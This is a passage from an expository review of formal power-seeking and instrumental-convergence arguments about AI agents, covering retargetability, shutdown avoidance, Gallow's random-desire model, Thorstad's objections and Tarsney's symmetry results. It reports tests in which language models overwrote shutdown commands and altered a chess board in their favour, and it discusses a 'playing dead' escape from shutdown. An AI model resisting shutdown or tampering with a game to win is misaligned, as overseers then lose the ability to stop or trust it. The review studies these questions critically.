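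Their simplest map is a three-by-three grid, where the agent has the most POWER in the centre and the least in the corners. Proposition 6.6 can't establish this ordering, because the centre has four neighbours and a corner has two, so no relabelling that keeps neighbouring cells adjacent can map one to the other. But POWER is easy to work out when γ is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, only the next cell matters, and a cell from which the agent has k choices, including staying put, has a POWER of about k/(k + 1). This is 3/4 for a corner, 4/5 for the middle of a side and 5/6 for the centre. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 9/10, because the agent can reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere and stay there.

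Harris and Suo also mapped a maze. When γ was 0.01, POWER was highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends, and all the junctions had about the same value. When γ was 0.99, POWER was concentrated around a few cells near the middle of the maze. For example, two of the junctions both give the agent four choices, but the far corner is at least ten steps from one, while no cell is more than seven steps from the other. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. Harris and Suo found the same shift from scattered junctions to the centre in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

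Harris noted that the POWER of each cell increases with the agent's horizon, and explained that a far-sighted agent can consider more options. POWER does increase in his gridworlds, but only because the agent can stay in any cell. In the eight-state world, the POWER of L1 falls as the horizon lengthens.

He also thought the concentration of POWER in a few cells hinted at competition between far-sighted agents, but he drew no firm conclusion from single-agent experiments. Proposition 5.5 implies that this evidence is weaker than the maps suggest. In the animation of the maze, the colours run from the lowest value to the highest at each discount rate, so small differences can look large. Every cell in the maze is within seven steps of the well-placed junction, so when γ is 0.99, moving the agent from that junction to any other cell reduces its POWER by at most 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07 on a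 scale from 0 to 1.

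## 2022 to 2024: agents that are not optimal

Harris and Suo could calculate optimal policies because their worlds were small, but nobody can do this for a world of realistic size. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals, though building one may be possible in confined settings such as chess.

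The swap argument relies on optimality. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms in the eight-state world makes an optimal agent change direction, because it always finds the best route. But an agent that has never learned that the right-hand door opens goes left or to Off under every reward function, so swapping the rewards never sends it right.

### Redirecting a decision

The argument can do without optimality if changing the agent's goal reliably changes where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call this property *retargetability*. They consider a decision rule with an adjustable parameter θ (theta), such as a utility function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement φ (phi) of the parameter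 turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

Each setting that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. This argument applies even if the agent doesn't maximise anything or observe the full state of its world.

The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function either. In one of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks A only when the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number redirects the rule to B. A rule that picks A for every parameter value is not retargetable, because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

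### Three outcomes

The main example reduces Pac-Man to three possible endings: a ghost kills the player at once, the player survives to eat a cherry, or the player survives to eat an apple. A contains only the death ending, and B contains the two fruit endings. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings in every possible order gives an orbit of six utility functions.

Three kinds of agent choose among the endings:

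- A maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility.
- A *satisficer* picks at random among the endings that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each utility. If death has a utility of 10, its probability is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵ + e⁰), or 99.3%.

| Utility of death | Members of the orbit | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives | Boltzmann-rational agent survives |
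|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 0.7% |

The maximiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent each favour survival under four utility functions and death under two. The satisficer favours survival under two, favours death under none and is evenly split under the other four. The paper's caption wrongly gives the satisficer the same two-thirds majority as the other agents. The satisficer still meets the formal definition of "most", because ties don't count.

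Averaged over the orbit's six utility functions, though, all three agents survive two-thirds of the time. Each agent's choice depends only on the endings' utilities, not their labels, so on average it reaches each ending a third of the time, and it survives in two of the three endings. Even an agent that tries to minimise utility survives under four of the six functions.

### From a bare majority to a large one

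A single rearrangement guarantees only that B does at least as well as A. In 2021, Turner and colleagues had asked whether more rearrangements would guarantee more, and the main theorem of the 2022 paper confirms that they do. It requires n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

- Each one turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The resulting settings are all ones the modeller considers possible.
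- No two of the resulting settings coincide.

Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This follows from the same kind of count that limited shutdown to a quarter of each orbit in the eight-state world.

In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because death can swap utilities with either the cherry or the apple. This gives the n/(n + 1) share that Turner's earlier post derived for optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli extend this result to any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, as long as the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.

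The extension covers some designs that people had proposed as safer than maximisers, including satisficers. It also covers one kind of *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. The proof assumes that the quantilizer starts from a uniform distribution over outcomes, so it doesn't cover one that starts from a distribution based on what a person would probably do.

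Turner and Tadepalli let agents aim for almost any outcome, including the worst, but they also make the demanding assumption that agents are good at achieving the outcome they aim for. An agent that picks an ending of Pac-Man at random and then steers towards it will usually have to survive for a while, whereas one that presses buttons at random will soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel.

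### Montezuma's Revenge

To see how this might apply to learning systems, Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was hard for AI for a long time because rewards are rare. The player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump.

Suppose an agent picks its first action according to a reward attached to each action. There are four alternatives to "down", so at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead the agent to pick something else as lead it to pick "down". The paper proves the same ratio for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions, records their rewards and settles on the one that looks best.

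Now suppose every action except "down" is fatal. An agent that chooses by final outcome will usually go down, because dying rules out most outcomes. The theorem therefore makes opposite predictions about the same action, depending on whether the parameter redirects the agent's actions or their long-run results.

The paper's next question is whether an agent would leave the first room if it chose according to what is on the screen at step 1,000. Leaving makes far more screens possible, since there are other rooms to stand in and other items to carry. If n times as many screens require leaving as do not, most reward functions favour leaving, by at least n to one (with n rounded down).

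A real learning algorithm also has to discover the way out of the room. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to learn to leave. No reward function makes it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, searches much more thoroughly. The paper also describes a hypothetical algorithm between these two that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more reward than the sword, swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword.

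Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. In their view, the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

The game offers only limited support for this. The analysis is semi-formal, involves no experiment, and extrapolates from a temple to the real world. The paper also lists cases where its results give no cause for concern: the AI might share human interests, its decisions might not be retargetable, or they might be retargetable only over immediate actions. A system trained to imitate people could be non-retargetable because it has no reward function to rearrange.

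### What reward does in training

The extrapolation also assumes that different rewards would give a trained system different goals. Turner questioned the usual version of this idea in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that try to get reward. In many training methods, the system acts, receives a reward and is then updated to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, and it doesn't need to know that reward exists.

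Suppose, for example, pressing a certain button would give the system an enormous reward. If the system has never pressed the button, and training has never reinforced thoughts about reward, then no update has inclined it to seize the button.

By March 2024, Turner was blunter about his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he blamed the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers for a great deal of wasted effort, including his own: "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems."

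Some commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* thought this went too far. They argued that a system that plans, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, would find the moves that earn the most reward if it searched through possible future moves for long enough. One reply was that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on a learned estimate of how good each position is, so the system as a whole needn't be aiming at reward. Another commenter asked about systems trained at length on the results of their actions until they learned to pursue outcomes in general. The reply, "You train for agency, you might well get agency", conceded the danger.

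Turner's objection applies more strongly to the 2021 theorems than to the 2022 one. The earlier theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Retargetability requires only that changing the rewards changes what the trained agent brings about, which could be true even if the agent never thought about reward. But someone would have to show that this holds for a particular training method, including in situations the agent never met in training.

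### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár assume that a trained agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's trained behaviour is optimal in all the states it visited during training, so its behaviour in training can't reveal which of these goals it has.

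Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are both goals compatible with the agent's training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár then place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. They assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of another unvisited state doesn't change the rewards received in training, so they treat the resulting reward function as compatible too. If n of the other states are suitable for this swap, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

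A state is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it and the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. For example, if the agent reaches the state ten steps later than it could shut down, and can then stay there forever, γ must be above about 0.84.

The threshold is this low because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, not at every later step as in the 2021 paper. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 1, the agent can instead get 0.2 at every step by staying on, and γ is 0.9. Staying on is then worth twice as much as shutting down, even though the shutdown reward is five times as large as the reward for each step. In the 2021 model, the same agent would shut down at once.

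Because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, the result also depends on the assumption that no reward is negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive a total of −1 by shutting down and −10 by staying on, so it would shut down.

Krakovna and Kramár also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to the states it knew in training. Their argument also needs a restriction on getting from the training states to the new state. Suppose that during training the agent could have gone to the new state, but learned to go elsewhere for a total reward of 2. This behavior is compatible with a goal that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for the state where the agent could stay. After the exchange, staying there is worth about 10, so going elsewhere is no longer the best choice and the new goal is not compatible with training. The proof works if the new situation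 is separate from the training states, as when designers put the agent in a new environment.

The agent in this result is still optimal, but for a goal it has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. The random draw is also disputable, and Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents want.

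### Agents that do shut down

Even when most goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, some don't. The designers of an agent with one of those goals would want to know whether it would still shut down in a slightly different world. Gunter and colleagues study this question for agents whose reward function is known.

They call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every policy that scores within ε (epsilon) of the optimum reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. To compare two MDPs, they use a *bisimulation* distance, which measures how differently two states behave:

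distance = the largest value, over all actions, of c₁ × (difference in reward) + c₂ × (distance between the next states)

The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and add up to 1. The definition is recursive because the next states may also differ in reward and in where they lead, as may the states after them.

The main theorem states that if an MDP is (N, ε)-safe, then any MDP less than some small distance δ away is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe. This means that in the new MDP, policies within ε/2 of optimal take at most N + 1 steps on average to shut down. The theorem requires every other state in the new MDP to be at least √δ away from the shutdown state.

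Without that requirement the conclusion can fail, as in an example called "playing dead". The modified world contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but has an action that lets the agent escape with probability δ at each step. If δ is 0.001, an agent that keeps taking that action stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average and then becomes active again. Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour. But in their formal construction, every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the lookalike, so no policy could shut the agent down for good, and the off switch is at least as much at fault as the agent.

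The definition of safety is also weak. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, any agent would shut down within a million steps on average, whatever it did in the meantime. The definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists, but not that it is large enough to cover the difference between a test and the real world.

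A second result in the paper assumes neither optimality nor a known reward function. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose actions are the *tokens*, or pieces of text, that it produces. Each state combines *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the model's input inside the network, with facts about the world that the model can't see. Gunter and colleagues bound how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs move away from those used in testing. The permitted changes may again be impractically small, but the result applies to the system that designers have, and they can estimate the probability at the test inputs by running it.

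### Tests on trained systems

Experimenters have also tested language models for resistance to shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models worked through a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut down. Some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. In another test, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play.

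These results bear on Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, since a model that has been shut down can't finish its maths problems. They provide much less evidence about the theorems, which concern the share of possible goals that favour an option. Here the experimenters supplied the task, and a model that resisted shutdown to finish it would do so because of that particular task. The behaviour could also have other causes, such as a trained habit of removing obstacles or confusion about which instruction had priority. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost at all.

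The chess test is even further from the theorems. Stockfish is an opponent, though it could count as part of the environment in an MDP if it followed a fixed rule. Altering the board helps a model win one game, but it doesn't obviously keep more outcomes reachable.

A closer test would train many agents in the same environment, rearranging the rewards among the possible outcomes for each agent, and count how many avoided shutdown. It would also show whether the training method was retargetable, because if it was, the agents' behaviour would change with the rewards.

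## 2024 to 2026: whether counting reward functions predicts what an agent will do

Until someone runs a test like that, a prediction about an unfamiliar agent has to rest on a count of its possible goals. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what such a count implies in ordinary decision theory, with no MDP and no reward at each step. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that its desires are effectively a random draw from all possible desires. He has doubts about this because, for instance, training Sia for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task.

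### Random desires

In Gallow's framework, a *world* is a way things could turn out. Sia's desires give each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies them. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to W, the act's expected utility is

P(W₁) × D(W₁) + P(W₂) × D(W₂) + …

and Sia chooses the act with the highest total. The onlooker doesn't know D, and Gallow calls Sia's desires random if the onlooker's uncertainty meets these conditions:

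- The average value the onlooker expects is the same for every world.
- A world is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values others.

Gallow also assumes that the description of each world includes what Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world, and Sia can care about the act itself. He calls decisions described this way *grand-world* decisions and thinks real decisions are like this. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity's atoms into computers.

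Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts to the other. This is because replacing the value of every world with its mirror image on the other side of the average reverses all of Sia's preferences between acts, and the mirrored desires are as likely as the originals. But when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice.

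### Leaving less to chance

Suppose that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected utility of an act with a certain outcome varies as much as the value of a single world. An act with many possible outcomes averages over many worlds, so high and low values tend to cancel and its expected utility stays near the middle. The spread is proportional to

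√(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available and more likely to be the worst. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The following example uses the probabilities from one of his illustrations.

| Act | Relative spread | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 38% |
| Fair coin toss between two outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
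| Equal chances of four outcomes | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow proves a limit to this bias. If Sia has n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. An act gets close to this minimum if its outcome is so uncertain that its expected utility is always about average, while every alternative has a certain outcome. It is then the best choice only when all n − 1 alternatives have below-average utility.

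This bias can favour shutdown. It explains why shutdown was best for about 46% of goals when the alternative was living in one of ten regions where chance moved the agent around. Gallow notes that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

Gallow does find a bias towards one item on Bostrom's list of instrumental values, the preservation of an agent's own goals. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It can end up in one of three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. Sia does best to keep its desires if either of the first two worlds is better than the third, which Gallow says has a probability of more than a half. If the values Sia assigns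 to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result can stand even if that is right, because it only concerns how often keeping the old desires has the higher expected utility by those desires. He doesn't claim that it holds for every decision.

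The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and the game ends when it takes a prize. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. The same kind of count shows that shutdown is optimal for only 1/(n + 1) of goals when an agent can settle in n other states. To this extent, Gallow's results support those of Turner and colleagues.

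But an act that may lead to further choices can also be dangerous. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because more plans begin that way. For a game of at most two rounds, with normally distributed desires, the probability of playing is about 64%. He concludes that a bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards self-preservation.

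### Why Gallow finds no bias towards resources

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving one's own intelligence. None of these reliably leads to more choices or leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may even be less able to predict what it will do next.

They can also have costs, so Gallow, like Thorstad, doesn't infer that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources at much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about Sia's desires. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

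A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* described a world of 1,000 numbers that an agent could edit over a million steps. The commenter expected that, for most random goals, the agent would begin by gaining resources and technology. Gallow answered that two biases work against each other. More plans may begin with a move that gains power, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in this example. He was confident only that, if Sia chooses a whole plan in advance, it is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans.

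The commenter replied that these even odds aren't decisive, because nearly all the plans that could be best might begin with better technology, even if none of them is more likely than not to beat a given rival. Similarly, in the prize game, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize as the second, but it still waits nine times out of ten. The commenter also suggested a version of the example meant to remove both biases, in which every outcome is certain and better technology lets the agent change a number by 0.1 at a time instead of 0.01, without giving it more actions.

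A simpler case shows the source of their disagreement. One knob can set a dial to −1 or +1, and another can set it to −10 or +10. If Sia's values for the four positions are independent draws from the same distribution, each knob is equally likely to offer the best one. If value instead rises or falls steadily along the dial, the second knob always offers the best one. Greater control over the world is useful for most goals only if goals have this kind of structure.

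Gallow's independence condition rules that structure out, but most goals that people can describe have it. Someone who likes paperclips will value a world with 1,001 of them about as much as a world with 1,000, and a world with a million much more. Gallow has therefore shown that pure randomness doesn't produce a general bias towards resources, but not that such a bias would be absent among more realistic goals.

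### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad takes Gallow's results to suggest that showing agents will seek power in a harmful way requires substantive assumptions about those agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he looks for these assumptions in the work of Turner and colleagues. His 2024 paper made five general objections to power-seeking theorems, while the 2026 paper makes three that are more closely tied to the mathematics.

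One objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs the premise that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this premise *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. The theorems concern shutdown. In the argument about catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take control, but not why the agent would try.

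Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of ten states, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. In one it is shut down, in one it has permanently taken control from humanity, and in the other eight it runs alongside people. The agent avoids shutdown for 90% of goals and takes control for 10%. If eight states were takeovers and one had it running alongside people, it would still avoid shutdown for 90% of goals, but it would take control for 80%.

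Seeking POWER doesn't imply that an agent would cause a catastrophe either. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Even if an agent values keeping its options open, it might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, which they illustrate with nation states. A state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may also care at least modestly about their people.

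Turner and colleagues can point out that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and that they offer the link to resources only as a conjecture. A defender could add that an agent that successfully resists shutdown has already taken some power from the people who wanted to shut it down. But how much more it would have to take depends on what those people would do next, which can't be determined from the theorems. The objection therefore still holds against using the theorems in arguments about catastrophe, though not against the theorems themselves.

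### Dreamland

The proportions in the ten-state example depend on how many states represent each kind of future. In his second objection, Thorstad uses this to reverse the prediction about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and only some harmless internal process happens there, such as counting sheep.

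If Dreamland has three states and the agent can stay in each of them, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room of the eight-state world. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as going left or going right, for most reward functions and at every discount rate.

For a very patient agent with uniformly distributed rewards, the shares are as follows.

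| States in Dreamland | Share of goals for which entering is best |
|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to Off) | 23.5% |
| 3 | 48.6% |
| 10 | 76.5% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

When Dreamland has ten states, the agent gives up everything outside it for 76.5% of goals, the same share for which it avoided Off in the original world.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland and teaching it how to get there. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it requires giving up the counting argument. If a thousand similar states should count as one, we can't use the number of states to judge how likely an agent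 is to avoid shutdown.

Dreamland is unconvincing as a safety measure. Designers want agents that do useful work, and an agent with that goal would stay out of Dreamland however many states it had. The proposal works best on agents with random goals, which nobody would choose to build. A real Dreamland would also need electricity and hardware, so an agent that wanted to stay there forever would have a reason to protect its power supply, unless the designers had made the agent unable to affect anything outside.

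The other answer is more promising, and Turner's extension to features offers a way to develop it. If rewards depend on a state's features instead of its label, and all the dreams have the same relevant features, then they all have the same reward, and ten dreams are worth no more to the agent than one. But the prediction depends on which features someone decides are relevant. The agent has the same ten-state Dreamland and the same moves in every row of the next table.

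| How rewards can vary | Share of goals for which entering Dreamland is best |
|---|---|
| Every state has its own reward | 76.5% |
| The ten dreams share one reward, and every other state has its own | 23.5% |
| Each room has one reward, and Dreamland has one | 33.3% |
| Both rooms share one reward, and Dreamland has another | 50% |

The theorems hold in all of these cases, but the rows differ in which goals the modeller treats as possible. A modeller who merges two states assumes that the agent never prefers one to the other. Representing life by thousands of states and shutdown by one therefore means assuming that agents may care about many differences between lives but none between shutdowns.

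One possible defense of this is that an agent has no more choices to make once it is off. But before it shuts down, it can still choose what to leave behind. An agent that cares about the world may prefer shutting down after finishing a hospital to shutting down after demolishing one. If each of these outcomes is a separate state in the model, Corollary 6.14 covers them only one at a time, as with Pac-Man's different game-over states.

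Dreamland is therefore a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, even if it would not work as a safety measure. A modeller who counts states to predict that a real agent will avoid shutdown needs some independent reason to think that the agent cares about the differences between those states.

### Rearranging an agent's values

Even if everyone agreed on the list of states, a count of reward functions might still say little about a particular agent. Thorstad's example is an agent in the original eight-state world with these values:

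(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The numbers are the rewards for, in order, Off, Start, L0, the other two states on the left, R0 and the other two states on the right. A patient agent with these rewards shuts down, because Off gives it 3 per step and every other state gives at most 2. If Off swaps rewards with one of the last two states, the agent goes right to collect the 3. If Off swaps with one of the two left-hand states worth 2, the agent goes left.

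The orbit of this reward function has 1,680 members. By average reward, Off is the only best choice for 321 of them and ties for best for another 149, while another option is strictly better for the remaining 1,210 (72%). But the agent maximises the values it has, and its choice doesn't depend on what it would do if those values were rearranged. Thorstad therefore calls the rearrangements *motivationally inert*.

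The results of Turner and colleagues hold for every orbit, including this agent's. They point out that the results apply even when we know which reward function the agent will optimise. This answers the complaint that the results depend on a convenient probability distribution, but not Thorstad's objection. If we know the agent has these values, we can work out directly that it will shut down.

Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to treat it as a measure of luck. On this reading, the agent could easily have had its values in a different order, and most of those orders would have made it avoid shutdown. So if we trained many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

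He replies with himself as the example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. A person with these values swapped could exist, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are also options, with values of −150 and −500, helping is the best choice in only a quarter of the ways to assign the four values to the four acts. That doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because the number of available crimes didn't shape his values in that way.

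He expects the same of a superintelligent agent that had learned its values from reasonably good but imperfect training. He notes that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training and the learning of values. In his 2024 paper, he made a related complaint, which he called *designer neutrality*. The theorems show how many bad reward functions come from rearranging a good one, but people choose reward functions with some judgement. At most, he thought, the theorems show that designers need to use it.

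Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this when they acknowledged that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. The theorems establish how many members favour an option, but converting that number into a probability requires knowing how likely each member is.

### Ignorance and symmetry

Tarsney treats the rearrangements as equally likely because he is trying to represent complete ignorance of an agent's final goals. Someone with no knowledge of those goals has no reason to expect the agent to value one outcome more than another, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order. Tarsney calls a probability distribution with this property *symmetric*.

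Symmetry is a weaker assumption than IID rewards because it doesn't require the rewards to be independent. For example, an onlooker might know that the agent's rewards are Thorstad's eight numbers but have no idea which states they belong to. These rewards aren't independent, since only one state can have the 3. But under symmetry, each of the 1,680 orders is equally likely. Shutting down isn't best in 72% of them, so the onlooker should think there is a 72% probability that it isn't best.

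I think this is the right answer for someone who is ignorant of the agent's goals, as long as the list of outcomes is settled. In the Dreamland example, an onlooker who is symmetric about ten separate dreams will expect the agent to enter Dreamland, while one who counts them as a single outcome will expect it to stay out. Being ignorant of the agent's goals gives the onlooker no basis for choosing between these lists.

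The people who train an agent also know more than this onlooker does. Tarsney allows for this by treating convergence as a *default tendency*, which training might remove. The argument for catastrophe then needs another premise, that before deploying an agent, developers can't be very confident they have removed the tendency. Tarsney isn't sure how hard this will be. He also describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as mainly negative, since they claim only that predictions of power-seeking lack support, and don't claim to show that agents won't seek power.

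Suppose designers try to give agents Thorstad's shutdown-seeking values and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 10% of agents end up with the same values in a random order. Counting the orbit shows that 72% of those orderings lead an agent to avoid shutdown, so about 7% of all the agents would avoid it. If the designers succeeded only half the time, the figure would be 36%. Only evidence about training can show how often training fails.

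Even the 72% figure is based on the assumption that training fails by shuffling values at random, and the failures Thorstad describes don't look random. In one, an agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Its new goal was similar to the intended one. Krakovna and Kramár get closer to such cases by considering only goals compatible with the agent's training, though they still assume that every compatible goal is equally likely.

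Thorstad also argues that capable systems will make fewer mistakes of this kind, because they understand what people mean. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act if being shut down conflicted with a goal it had learned.

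Thorstad's objection therefore holds against anyone who uses the count to predict the behaviour of an agent whose training they know something about. It is much weaker against someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals and has good reason to use the list of outcomes. Designers could rely on the count only if they had reason to think that their training had failed and had left the agent's values in a nearly random order.

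## 2025: when power can be ranked, and the case of absolute power

Tarsney (2025) asks which of an agent's choices an observer could predict without knowing anything about the agent's goals. His paper, which came out in June and was still under review in August, omits most of the structure of an MDP. The agent has no discount rate and receives no intermediate rewards, so it cares only about the final outcome.

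### Trees and lotteries

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a *decision tree*. The agent chooses the branch at some points and the branch is random at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A complete plan for the tree gives each outcome a probability, and a list of such probabilities is a *lottery*. The agent can also pick between plans at random, so it can obtain any mixture of their lotteries.

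When the agent takes a branch, it moves into a smaller tree, or *subtree*, where only some lotteries are still available. It values the subtree at the expected utility of the best available lottery. Roughly, a subtree gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

The onlooker treats the agent's utility function as a random draw from a distribution that meets three conditions:

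- It is *symmetric* in the sense already explained, so the same utilities in a different order are equally likely.
- It is *regular*, which means that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*. An agent that valued all outcomes equally would have no goals, so such agents have probability zero.

A *random agent* has a utility function of this kind, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. The agent is also certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution.

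He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of subtrees. If a random agent has to choose between two subtrees, the ranking is

- *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

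The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions, so a ranking that works only for uniform utilities doesn't count.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney considers four relations between subtrees:

- *Inclusion*: one subtree offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more.
- *Interiority*: every lottery in the smaller set lies inside the larger set with room on all sides, so the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.
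- *Permuted inclusion*: inclusion holds once some outcomes are relabelled.
- *Permuted interiority*: interiority holds once some outcomes are relabelled.

For example, suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and one branch leads to a fixed lottery that gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table compares this branch with four more powerful alternatives. The percentages assume that each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

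| Relation | What the other branch offers | Chance that a random agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The same lottery, or (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 75% |
| Interiority | The same lottery, with the power to shift 1/12 from any outcome to any other | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | 50% |
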